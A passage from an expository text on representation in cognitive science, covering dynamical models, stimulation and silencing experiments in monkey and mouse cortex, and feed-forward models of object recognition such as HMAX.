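dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

in which φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the speed. Moving in step (φ = 0) is stable for all such values. Alternating (φ = 180 degrees) is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a, and the ratio of b to a falls as the fingers speed up. The equation therefore predicts a sudden switch, with no variable for a plan or an instruction.

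The finger equation is better evidence than the governor that a dynamical model can explain human behaviour, but it doesn't settle the question of representation. It relates the two fingers' movements to each other but doesn't describe what happens in the nervous system to keep them together. The equation would fit equally well whether or not states in the brain represented the fingers' positions. Bechtel thought that some dynamical models explain as a physical law does, by showing that a case follows from a general regularity. He saw this as a complement to explanations that identify a system's parts.

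### Acting on what is absent

Allen, Herbert and the governor all respond to things that are present and affect them throughout, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that many mental tasks differ in this respect, and called these tasks "representation-hungry".

Some of these tasks concern things that are absent or do not exist. A person who plans next week's journey, or wonders what would have happened if she had missed the train, cannot get the information by looking again. Something in her has to take the place of the missing situation if her behaviour is to fit it. Other tasks concern things that are present but share no simple physical feature. Coins, paintings and letters can all be valuable, but they do not all reflect light in some distinctive way. Someone who treats them alike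 needs an internal state that responds to their value.

An example of the first sort came from Brooks's own laboratory, where Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto around 1990. Toto wandered through offices and detected landmarks such as walls and corridors. It assigned a small program to each new landmark and linked it to the programs for neighbouring landmarks. When someone sent Toto back to an earlier landmark, activity spread through these links from the destination to the robot's present position and guided its route. Toto had no central planner, and its map was spread over many small programs, as Brooks's approach required. But it still needed a map, because its sonar could not detect distant places such as a corridor on the far side of the building.

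Clark and Toribio's argument is strong for tasks like Toto's, where an absent thing guides behaviour in detail. It does not prove that an animal needs a representation whenever its target disappears. A dog that loses sight of a rabbit might keep running in the right direction from momentum alone, without representing the rabbit. An experimenter could test this by moving the rabbit's hiding place or putting an obstacle in the dog's path, and seeing whether the dog still heads for the place where the rabbit disappeared. The argument also leaves open whether a representation must resemble a sentence, a map or a constantly changing pattern of activity.

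Bechtel concluded from this part of the debate that low-level representations, like the arm angle or the responses of cells in a frog's retina, are needed to explain how simple systems coordinate with their surroundings. He thought that any higher-level representations for planning and reasoning are probably built on these. But he credited van Gelder and his allies with making people ask, for each piece of behaviour, whether it requires the higher-level kind.

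### Which arguments count against representations

McClamrock's arguments count only against explanations that ignore the surroundings of the part or animal being explained. A valve is a choke only because of the carburettor around it, and his animals can get by with little computing only because their surroundings are regular. These arguments give no reason to think that animals lack internal representations. He believed that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, which presupposes that thoughts have content.

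Brooks's robots go further, since they are evidence against the view that a system must build a full model of its surroundings before it can act. In Marr's account, early vision extracts everything useful from the image, whatever the animal is doing. But if an animal works as Herbert did, it may extract only what its current activity requires. The partial readings that guide the activity would still be representations by the definition used here.

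Of these arguments, only van Gelder's is directed at representation itself, and its success depends on how strictly representation is defined. The governor contains a representation by the weaker definition but not by Ramsey's stricter one. Even by the stricter definition, the example shows only that a system can steadily control something present without a representation of it. Extending the conclusion to people or animals would require studying a task in which they too might rely on continuous contact with the thing they are responding to. Researchers have tested one such task, catching a ball, in detail.

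## Stimulating and silencing neurons to test what they cause, from 1990 to 2026

Since 1990, neuroscientists have activated small groups of neurons in monkeys and mice with electricity or light, or silenced them with drugs, while the animals made decisions. Silencing neurons tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the animal does worse without them. Activating neurons tests whether their activity is sufficient to change the decision while the rest of the brain works as usual. Experimenters can also check whether the change matches what the neurons represent. For example, activating neurons that respond to upward motion should make the animal act as if it had seen upward motion. Such a match is the best evidence an experiment can offer that a representation drives behaviour.

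### Biasing a monkey's judgement of motion

The strongest case comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where more than 90 per cent of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated such cells in rhesus monkeys. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment and two others on the same area.

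In all three, a monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while a cloud of dots flickered elsewhere on the screen. A percentage of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then reported which of two opposite directions it had seen by looking at one of two lights, and received a drink if it was right. It could only guess when no dots moved together, and was nearly always right when many did.

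The team first damaged MT on one side of the brain with a toxin that kills nerve cells. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the opposite half of its visual field. It did as well as before in the other half, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes in the affected half. MT was therefore necessary for normal performance on this task. But the monkey recovered within a week of daily practice. In another monkey, the team destroyed all of MT on one side, and the deficit was permanent, though smaller than in the first week. Other parts of the brain could evidently compensate for some of the loss of MT.

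The damage did not show what MT contributes because, as Newsome and colleagues pointed out, MT might only excite another area that carries the signals about direction. So they recorded from 60 MT cells during the task and calculated how well an observer could judge the direction by comparing each cell's firing with that of an imaginary cell that preferred the opposite direction. For one cell, this observer needed 4.4 per cent of the dots to move together to be right 82 per cent of the time, and the monkey needed 6.1 per cent. For 76 per cent of the cells, the two thresholds were within a factor of two of each other. MT cells therefore carry enough information for the task, but decoding that information does not show whether the monkey uses it.

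The stimulation experiment addressed this gap. Cells in MT that prefer the same direction lie close together in columns, so a weak current can excite a group with similar preferences. The team placed the dots in the part of the visual field where the cells responded, and moved them either in the cells' preferred direction or in the opposite one. On half the trials, in random order, they passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode while the dots were on the screen.

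The size of the effect can be expressed in dots. Let C be the percentage of dots moving together, counted as negative when they move against the preferred direction, and let E be 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. A standard way to describe the monkey's choices is

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bC + sE))

in which a is the monkey's general bias, b is its sensitivity to motion and s is the effect of the current. Stimulation then has the same effect as adding s/b per cent of dots moving in the preferred direction. In one experiment, this figure was 7.7 per cent, and in another it was 20.1 per cent. In the second case, the monkey judged a display in which a fifth of the dots moved against the preferred direction roughly as it would normally judge a display with no overall motion.

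The team stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant shift in the monkeys' choices at 30 of them. At 29 of those 30, the shift was toward the direction that the cells preferred. In one case, the team moved the electrode a quarter of a millimetre, to cells with the opposite preference, and the bias reversed. The current had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which the cells responded. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation experiments, Cicmil and Krug (2015) add that a current of 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. A stronger current presumably excites cells with many different preferences, which amounts to adding noise.

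### Why the direction of the shift matters

These results show that activity in a small group of MT cells is sufficient to change a decision about motion, at least when the monkey is already watching moving dots. They also support a causal role for content, because Newsome and colleagues could use the cells' preferred direction to predict which way the choices would shift. The current probably did not act directly on the eye movements, because the team tested cells with many different preferred directions and the positions of the lights varied accordingly.

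The activity also fits the definition of a representation used so far. It carries information about motion, affects the choice, and can be wrong, as when the current makes a monkey choose upward while the dots drift down. The monkey must also use the activity because of the information it carries, and Dretske's idea about learning gives a reason to think it does. The experimenters rewarded the monkeys only for matching their eye movements to the motion, so training could connect MT activity to those movements only because the activity indicated motion. Egan could still reply that the connections alone cause the choice, and no electrode experiment would refute her. But to predict what the current will do, one has to know which direction the cells prefer.

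Stimulating cells tuned to a feature does not always bias judgements of that feature. Stimulating MT produced no significant shift at 32 of the 62 sites, and Cicmil and Krug collect cases in which stimulation biased one judgement but not another. A neighbouring area contains cells that respond both to the visual flow produced by moving forward and to signals from the balance organs. Stimulating these cells biased monkeys' judgements of where they were heading when they relied on vision, but not when they relied on balance. In MT itself, stimulating cells tuned to disparity biased judgements of coarse differences in depth but not fine ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to support the fine judgements.

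Cicmil and Krug's other example uses pictures like those Julesz made. If every black dot in one eye's picture is white in the other's, people see no coherent depth, yet some cells in visual cortex still respond consistently to the disparity. An observer could decode from these cells a depth that the viewer does not see.

### Silencing an area that follows the decision

Cells in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, seemed even more closely linked to decisions than cells in MT. Each LIP cell is most active when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. During the motion task, if one of the two choice targets is in that place and the evidence favours it, the cell's firing climbs gradually, and it climbs faster when the motion is stronger. Many researchers concluded that LIP cells add up the signals from MT over time, and that the monkey decides when the total reaches a threshold.

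Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared how well activity in areas MT and LIP predicted monkeys' choices with the effect of silencing each area. They measured prediction using choice probability. Suppose a monkey sees the same stimulus many times and chooses one direction on some trials and the other direction on the rest. If we draw one trial at random from each group, a cell's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on the trial with its preferred choice. A value of 0.5 means that firing is unrelated to choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

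To silence the cells, the team injected muscimol, a drug that stops nerve cells from firing but spares fibres passing through the region. They used an array of electrodes a millimetre from the injection to confirm that the cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 per cent. When the team moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, performance recovered. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys' bias did not change measurably.

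Silencing LIP did affect another task, in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkeys could look at the remembered position of either. With LIP silenced on one side, they chose the target on the opposite side about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side were slightly less accurate. Katz and colleagues had therefore silenced neurons that matter for choosing where to look, yet the monkeys still judged the motion as well as before.

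The small network with two hidden units, described earlier, suggests two ways that LIP activity could follow a decision so closely and yet be unnecessary for it. LIP may be like the unit that carries a copy of the signal and has no influence on the output. Some other area could form the decision and send the result to LIP, perhaps to prepare the eyes to move. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* makes a similar point about two other areas, where choice probabilities can reflect feedback from later stages rather than a contribution to the choice. Alternatively, LIP may be like a unit in the rewired network, where either unit alone could keep the output on. In that case, LIP normally influences the decision, but the monkey can still decide without it.

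Katz and colleagues allowed for the second possibility but gave several reasons to doubt it. They saw no sign that performance started poor and then improved, within or across sessions. The monkeys did not begin to rely more on the early or late part of the motion. In six further sessions, the team put both targets on the side affected by the drug, to make it harder for the other half of the brain to help, and performance again did not clearly change.

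### When the rest of the brain compensates

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, obtained a different result when they silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had silenced. They had first mapped the full extent of the LIP cells that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus gave the cells an artificial receptor that reduces their firing when the animal receives a particular drug. Two of the monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

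In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. Across the sessions that began with a clear bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the target opposite the silenced side was correct, and 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the other target was. The bias then faded and had almost disappeared by the five-hundredth trial. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions, although recordings showed that the cells were still silent. When tested at the end of the day, two of the monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so the recovery seems to have been specific to the decision task.

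Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Their result conflicts with a definition that other neuroscientists still use. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, take an area to have a causal role in a function if it is necessary, meaning that damage to the area leads to loss of the function. By that test, LIP would have a causal role for the first few hundred trials and none afterwards, even though the silenced cells had not changed. A more reasonable interpretation is that LIP contributed to the decision and other areas learned to replace it.

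This reply is convincing evidence that LIP has a causal role in the choice, but it doesn't establish that LIP has this role because it represents accumulated evidence. If LIP cells hold the running total of evidence, we might expect silencing them to make the monkey less sensitive to motion, which is the effect Katz and colleagues looked for. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias against one side, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity. They argue that a bias should be expected, because the untouched LIP in the other half of the brain still represents the evidence for and against both targets. But a monkey that attended less to one side would also show a bias.

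Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP with a current slightly biased monkeys toward the target that the stimulated cells represented, and changed their response times by about as much as the theory of accumulated evidence predicts. Katz and colleagues were not persuaded, because the current can also excite areas connected to LIP. The effect was also small, which makes it weaker evidence than the shifts from stimulating MT.

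### Testing a different role for LIP

Katz and colleagues had put a choice target, rather than the moving dots, in the part of the visual field that the drug affected. They suggested that putting the dots there instead might show more clearly what LIP contributes. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tried this in 2019 and found that silencing LIP impaired decisions more when the affected part contained the stimulus than when it contained a target. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) interprets the work of Freedman's group as showing that LIP helps to evaluate the stimuli that matter for a task, whichever part of the body makes the response.

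That would make LIP more than an area for planning eye movements, but the evidence is mixed. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, silenced the area while monkeys chose freely between targets, and concluded that its role was largely tied to eye movements. Their monkeys did not have to classify anything, so both findings can be true. Cells near LIP also respond to the number of objects in view, but *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017), which silenced the region, did not find that judgements of number depended on it in particular.

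The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements, exchanges signals with LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the colliculus with a drug made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak. With the weakest motion, the delay was about five times the delay that the drug caused in a simple eye movement. If the drug had only slowed eye movements, it would have added about the same delay to every trial. The longer delay with weak motion is what one would predict if the monkeys needed more evidence before they stopped deliberating, so the experiment provides evidence that the colliculus helps to end deliberation.

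Researchers are also using drugs to find out how much of a signal's correlation with choices comes from the cells around the electrode. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, published in June 2026, describes recordings of slow voltage changes in MT while two monkeys judged motion, and in another visual area, V4, while two others judged form. The experimenters measured how well these voltages predicted choices before and after they silenced the local cells. If a signal still predicts choices when the local cells are silent, the remaining correlation cannot come from those cells' effect on the decision. The voltages combined signals from distinct sources, which appear at different frequencies. A single choice probability for an area can therefore mix activity that contributes to the decision with activity that results from it.

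### Activating chosen cells with light

An electrode excites the cells near its tip, which works in MT because neighbouring cells there prefer the same direction of motion, but in mouse visual cortex neighbouring cells often prefer different stimuli. Optogenetics offers more control. As Verma and Kumar explain, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the cells, and light then makes ions flow across the cell membrane, which triggers or prevents firing. By shaping laser light into a hologram, an experimenter can target individual cells scattered among others.

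In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to distinguish two orientations of a striped pattern. They recorded which cells in the visual cortex responded to each orientation, then used light to activate a group of cells that responded mainly to one of them. The mice responded as they had learned to respond to that orientation. Once the light had activated enough cells, many others tuned to the same orientation also became active, and the resulting activity resembled the response to a real pattern. The same year, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues reported that activating just two well-chosen cells could reactivate a larger group and improve a mouse's performance in a visual task. Activating cells unrelated to the task made performance worse.

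These experiments extend the MT result because the experimenters chose cells by what they respond to, regardless of where they lay. This makes a mouse's response hard to explain as a side effect of exciting one place in the brain. The experiments show that activating such cells can be enough to produce the learned response, even with no pattern on the screen. But the activity spread to other cells, so the experiments do not show that the two cells, or the group first activated, produced the response by themselves. They also do not show that the chosen cells are necessary, since the mouse might use different cells with the same preference on another occasion.

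Light can also silence cells within a fraction of a second, which gives the brain less time to compensate. Jeurissen and colleagues mention an experiment in which monkeys appeared to compensate within a single trial when light suppressed cells in MT. If the brain can adjust that fast, even the first 100 trials after a drug injection may underestimate what an area normally does.

### A microprocessor with parts removed

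Silencing a brain area can have too little effect, but removing parts of a system can also produce clear effects that suggest the wrong explanation. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in 2017 with a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s with about 3,500 transistors. They studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain, treating the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its "behaviours". They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

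Disabling many of the transistors made no difference, and disabling many others stopped all three games. But disabling some stopped only one game. A transistor helps to perform some elementary operation, such as adding two digits, and one game may happen to need that operation at a moment when the others do not. An investigator who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that these transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

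This undermines the argument from double dissociation, which neuroscientists value. In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one ability, and damage to another area impairs a second. Verma and Kumar say that this pattern gives more confidence that the two functions are separate and located in different places. Disabling different transistors can stop different games, which is the same pattern, yet no part of the chip is devoted to a game. An investigator can therefore know that a part is necessary for a behaviour without knowing what it computes.

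Jeurissen and colleagues point out that silencing one brain area can disrupt another that suddenly loses its usual input, so the loss of a function need not mean that the silenced area performed it. The chip does not have this complication. It is a less serious worry for MT, where the evidence does not come from silencing alone. MT cells respond to motion, silencing them impairs judgements of motion, and activating them shifts those judgements towards the cells' preferred direction. Anyone who claimed that MT only provides general support for another area would have to explain why the shift depends on the preferences of the cells around the electrode.

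### Circuits and populations

The philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer call one way of explaining cognition Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing how one nerve cell acts on the next. They take research on the moving-dots task as a typical example. The explanation follows the signal from cells in MT to cells in LIP, which add it up until the total reaches a threshold and the eyes move. Barack and Krakauer prefer explanations they call Hopfieldian, after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute through the combined activity of many units.

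In a Hopfieldian explanation, the state of a population of cells is a point in a space that has one dimension for each cell. Representations are regions of this space, or of a simpler space within it, and computations are movements through the space or transformations from one space to another. On this view, individual cells and their connections explain how the population behaves as it does, but they are not part of the primary explanation of a decision or a memory. Similarly, we can explain why a ball broke a window by its speed and hardness, without describing its molecules.

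Their main example comes from recordings in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In one task the monkeys had to recognise the sequence, and in another they had to pick out the pictures from a larger set. Some cells responded to a combination, such as a certain picture in only one of the tasks. These cells let a simple decoder, which adds up weighted signals, make distinctions that it otherwise could not. For example, it cannot pick out "picture A in the first task or picture B in the second" using only cells that respond to the picture and cells that respond to the task, but it easily can with cells that respond to the combinations. The researchers estimated how many independent ways the population's activity could vary, and found fewer on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when they left the responses to combinations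 out of the analysis.

Barack and Krakauer conclude that the monkeys erred because the population of neurons could represent fewer distinctions. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, a weakness that the stimulation experiments were designed to overcome. A lapse in attention could have both reduced the variety of activity and caused the mistakes. To test this, an experimenter would have to reduce that variety directly and see whether mistakes follow.

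The motion experiments are also compatible with both kinds of explanation. A Sherringtonian can say that the current in MT adds to a signal on its way to the next stage, and a Hopfieldian can say that it pushes the whole population's activity toward the region of state space that represents one direction. The results from LIP count against a chain in which every decision must pass through one area, but a Sherringtonian can account for them by adding parallel routes to the circuit.

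Barack and Krakauer also set a stricter standard for what counts as a representation. They require, among other things, that it can occur without its usual cause, as when someone thinks about an aeroplane with none in sight. A cell that fires only while something is moving in front of the eyes would fail. An electrode can produce MT activity that does not match the dots, but this shows only that an experimenter can separate the activity from its usual cause. The activity would meet the standard only if the monkey's own brain could produce and use it when no motion is present, for instance while remembering which way the dots had moved. The 1990 experiment shows that MT activity, which represents motion by the weaker definition, affects decisions accordingly, but it cannot show that the activity meets the stricter standard.

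## How far feed-forward processing explains object recognition, from 1996 to 2026

Recognising an object in a photograph is often much faster than judging weak motion, for which a monkey may need to watch the dots for some time. People can tell whether an unfamiliar picture contains an animal after seeing it for a fiftieth of a second, and many researchers have taken this speed as evidence that the brain recognises objects in a single feed-forward sweep. If they are right, the first of the three assumptions holds for at least one important ability, even though Marr's own stereo algorithms contained loops. The sweep would run through the ventral stream, a series of areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to particular kinds of object, such as faces.

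### An animal in 150 milliseconds

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked participants to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. Participants were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Because reaction time includes the time needed to move, the team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. From about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the signal at the front of the head was more negative on trials without an animal than on trials with one. The team concluded that the brain can finish the visual processing for this task in under 150 milliseconds.

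Thorpe and Gautrais, in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, explain why so little time seems to rule out most loops. In monkeys, cells in the temporal lobe respond selectively to faces 80 to 100 milliseconds after a face appears. A signal from the retina has to pass through about ten stages to reach them, which allows at most 10 milliseconds per stage. The signal takes part of that time to travel along nerve fibres, so each stage has perhaps 5 to 10 milliseconds to process it. Most cortical cells fire fewer than 100 times a second, or at most about once in 10 milliseconds, so a stage has to pass on its result before most of its cells have fired twice. Going to the next area and back before continuing would add at least two steps.

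A cell that fires only once cannot convey information through its firing rate. Thorpe and Gautrais suggested that the order in which cells fire could carry information instead, because the most strongly excited cells reach their threshold first. Six cells can fire in 720 different orders. In their simulation of the retina and the first stages of the cortex, each retinal cell fired exactly once, and cells in the later layers still picked out contours of different orientations.

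Practice does not seem to shorten the process. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new photographs as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the visual system cannot reduce the number of processing stages, even for familiar pictures.

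### Doubts about the timing

The signal at 150 milliseconds may not reflect recognition. Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition*, pointed out that photographs of animals differ from other nature photographs in simple ways. In their collection, scenes without animals varied much more from top to bottom than from side to side, while scenes with animals varied about equally in all directions. Early visual areas could respond to such a difference before the brain had identified anything.

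When Johnson and Olshausen repeated the animal task, the signals began to diverge at 137 milliseconds. In a second task, a word such as "dog" named a new target before each picture. Across participants, every picture served as both a target and a non-target, so any difference between the conditions had to depend on what people recognised. This difference began between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It began later when the participant responded later, whereas the timing of the early difference in the animal task had not varied with response time.

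These results leave more time for loops, but they don't show that recognition always takes so long. Comparing each picture with a new word may have added a step that the original task did not require. People can also start to look toward a photograph of an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds, and simple differences between the images did not explain these eye movements. So some recognition is probably finished by 150 milliseconds, though the original signal does not prove it.

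The claim that loops are slow is also open to question, though it seems natural if one pictures a network that updates in rounds, as Marr and Poggio's stereo network did. Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues (2001), in *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, simulated four layers of cells whose voltages changed continuously. At any moment some cells were already close to firing, so a new signal affected them almost at once, and they affected their neighbours within a few milliseconds. With forward connections alone, information reached each layer about 5 milliseconds after the previous one. Learned connections within a layer could contribute usefully in as little as 15 milliseconds per layer, even when noise made the task harder.

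Panzeri and colleagues estimated that the visual system has 10 to 20 milliseconds per stage, so loops of this kind could just fit. Feedback can also affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to evidence cited in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. The timing argument therefore counts against long loops through distant areas, but not against short loops within an area or between neighbouring areas.

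### The Riesenhuber–Poggio model

Supporters of the feed-forward view also had to show that a system without loops could recognise objects. In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published a model, later known as HMAX, that did this for simple shapes.

The model was meant to explain recordings from monkeys that had learned to recognise bent paperclips. Some IT cells responded strongly to one view of one paperclip and weakly to other paperclips. They still responded when the same paperclip appeared larger, smaller or in a different place, although the monkeys had seen it at only one size and position in training. This is hard to explain because moving a paperclip changes which retinal cells it excites, whereas two different paperclips in the same place may excite nearly the same ones.

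Riesenhuber and Poggio's model alternates layers of simple units (S), which make it selective, with layers of complex units (C), which make it tolerant of changes in position and size. The names come from cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to a bar of a certain orientation in a certain place, while a complex cell responds to that orientation anywhere in a larger region.

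A simple unit compares its inputs with a stored template. In the general form that Poggio and his colleagues later used, its output is

y = exp( −[(w₁ − x₁)² + … + (wₙ − xₙ)²] / 2σ² )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, w₁ to wₙ are the values in the template, and σ sets how quickly the output falls as the inputs depart from it. A perfect match gives 1. A complex unit passes on the largest of its inputs:

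y = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

In the 1999 version, the input is an image of 160 by 160 pixels. The units of the first layer, S1, measure how well each small patch of the image matches a light-and-dark pattern at one of four orientations. They multiply the patch by the pattern, point by point, and add up the results, instead of using the exponential formula. Each unit in the next layer, C1, takes the maximum response of S1 units with the same orientation but different positions and sizes. A C1 unit can therefore indicate that there is a vertical edge somewhere in its region, but not exactly where.

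An S2 unit combines two C1 units with different orientations, and its template has both fully active. With σ = 1, its output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, if one input is 1 and the other is 0. Four orientations make six pairs, so there are six types of S2 unit. The C2 layer takes the maximum over the whole image for each pair and for each of the four single orientations, which makes ten C2 units. A view-tuned unit stores the ten C2 values that a particular paperclip produces and responds most when they occur again.

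The complex units take a maximum because several poor matches can add up to more than one good match. Suppose three S1 units feed a C1 unit. An edge in the right orientation might produce outputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while a cluttered patch with no such edge might produce 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The sums are 1.1 and 1.2, so a unit that added its inputs would respond more to the clutter. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.4, so a unit that takes the maximum responds more to the edge.

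Riesenhuber and Poggio tested 21 view-tuned units, each trained on one view of a different paperclip. They counted a unit as tolerating a change if it still responded more to its own paperclip than to any of 60 others. On average, the units tolerated rotation in depth over a range of 31 degrees, changes in size over a little more than a factor of four, and shifts in position over 4.6 degrees of the visual field. For the monkeys' cells, the corresponding figures were about 42 degrees, a factor of four and 4 degrees. The 42-degree figure is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the monkeys had seen the paperclips rocking back and forth in training.

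The basic model performed poorly in clutter, recognising a paperclip in only 40 per cent of cases when a second one appeared in the image. Another version used 256 types of feature instead of ten, and each view-tuned unit received input from the 40 features that its paperclip excited most. This version recognised the paperclip in 90 per cent of cases.

HMAX keeps Marr's idea of a fixed series of representations, but it recognises an object by its resemblance to stored views rather than by building a 3D model. It therefore needs training on several views to recognise the object from every side. Riesenhuber and Poggio called the model purely feed-forward, but they thought the cortex might compute the maximum through inhibition between neighbouring cells, possibly with recurrent connections. If so, signals could travel in one direction between areas and still loop within each area, much as they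 did in the 1976 stereo network.

### Comparing the model with people

In *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (2007), Serre, Oliva and Poggio tested a larger version of the model, with about ten million units, on photographs. The intermediate layers first learned templates from unlabelled natural images. Then the top layers learned the task from labelled examples. A final unit computed a weighted sum of the features, y = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, using learned weights, and the model classified the photograph as "animal" if the sum was positive. Poggio later argued that Marr's scheme should have included learning.

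The test used 600 photographs of animals, ranging from close-ups of heads to small animals in the distance, and 600 photographs without animals. The model trained on half of the photographs and then classified the rest. Twenty-four people saw each photograph for 20 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 30 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for 80 milliseconds.

Serre and colleagues used the mask to make the comparison fair to a model without feedback, because by the time a higher area could send signals back, the lower areas would be responding to the noise. This reasoning was supported by earlier recordings from cells, in which a mask left the first part of a cell's response to an image almost unchanged but cut off the later part, which includes the effects of feedback. The team estimated that feedback from higher areas should begin to matter when the mask comes more than about 40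 to 60 milliseconds after the image.

People were right about 80 per cent of the time and the model 82 per cent, and they tended to make the same mistakes. For each picture, Serre and colleagues compared the percentage of people who reported an animal with the percentage of test runs in which the model did. The correlation ranged from 0.60 for distant animals to 0.84 for animals whose bodies filled the picture. The team had not adjusted any of the model's settings to fit the human results.

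In a further experiment, Serre and colleagues varied the delay between the picture and the mask. The model's hit rate matched people's when the mask began 50 to 80 milliseconds after the picture. People did better than the model when the delay was longer or there was no mask. They left open whether feedback explained this advantage. It was small, since people who saw the mask after 50 milliseconds were only about 5 per cent less accurate than people who saw no mask. The model did worse on more cluttered pictures. A version in which signals from higher layers limited processing to a region around the animal did better with distant animals.

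The agreement on individual pictures is good evidence that the same pictures were difficult for the model and for people. It is weaker evidence that they used the same process, because some pictures are hard for almost any system. Pictures of distant animals, for example, contain fewer useful pixels. The mask also does not completely isolate feed-forward processing. It might interrupt feed-forward signals that are still arriving, and loops that take only 15 milliseconds could finish before it appears. The experiment makes it likely that people can do this task without much feedback from distant brain areas, but it does not show how they see when nothing interrupts processing.

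### Pictures that take longer to recognise

Anatomists have found many connections that could carry feedback. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feed-forward connection in the ventral stream has at least one connection alongside it that is not feed-forward. But a connection may exist without contributing to a particular task. *Beyond core object recognition* describes a common compromise, in which a single feed-forward sweep largely solves "core" recognition, the rapid identification of objects despite changes in position, size and rotation. In this view, recognising objects partly hidden behind others requires more than this sweep.

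Deep convolutional neural networks let researchers test this idea on a large scale. Like HMAX, they apply the same set of templates across an image, layer after layer, but they have more layers and learn all their templates by reducing their errors on labelled photographs. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) argued that a simple classifier could identify objects as easily from the best networks' activity as from activity in IT. Because these networks are feed-forward, this raised the possibility that the brain's loops contribute little to core recognition.

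Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, found hundreds of "challenge" images that monkeys and people recognised much better than the networks did. They compared these with control images that the primates found equally easy and that the networks recognised at least as well as the primates did. If the brain uses loops to recognise the challenge images, its answer should take longer to appear for them than for the control images.

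Kar and colleagues recorded from many sites in IT and trained a simple decoder to identify the object from the activity in each 10-millisecond interval. They defined an image's solution time as the time when the decoder first matched the animal's accuracy. This was about 30 milliseconds later for the challenge images than for the control images.

The networks also predicted later IT activity poorly. Their top layers accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation that images caused in the earliest IT responses. The same layers accounted for less than 20 per cent between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when solutions emerged for many of the challenge images. Very deep networks and shallower networks with loops predicted these late responses better.

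Thirty milliseconds is long enough for one or two of the short loops that Panzeri and colleagues simulated. But the better fit of very deep networks shows that loops are not the only possible explanation for the late responses. A system can do more processing either by reusing its layers or by adding new ones, as was true of the 1976 stereo algorithm. Reuse is more plausible for the brain, which is known to have recurrent connections but not a much deeper series of areas.

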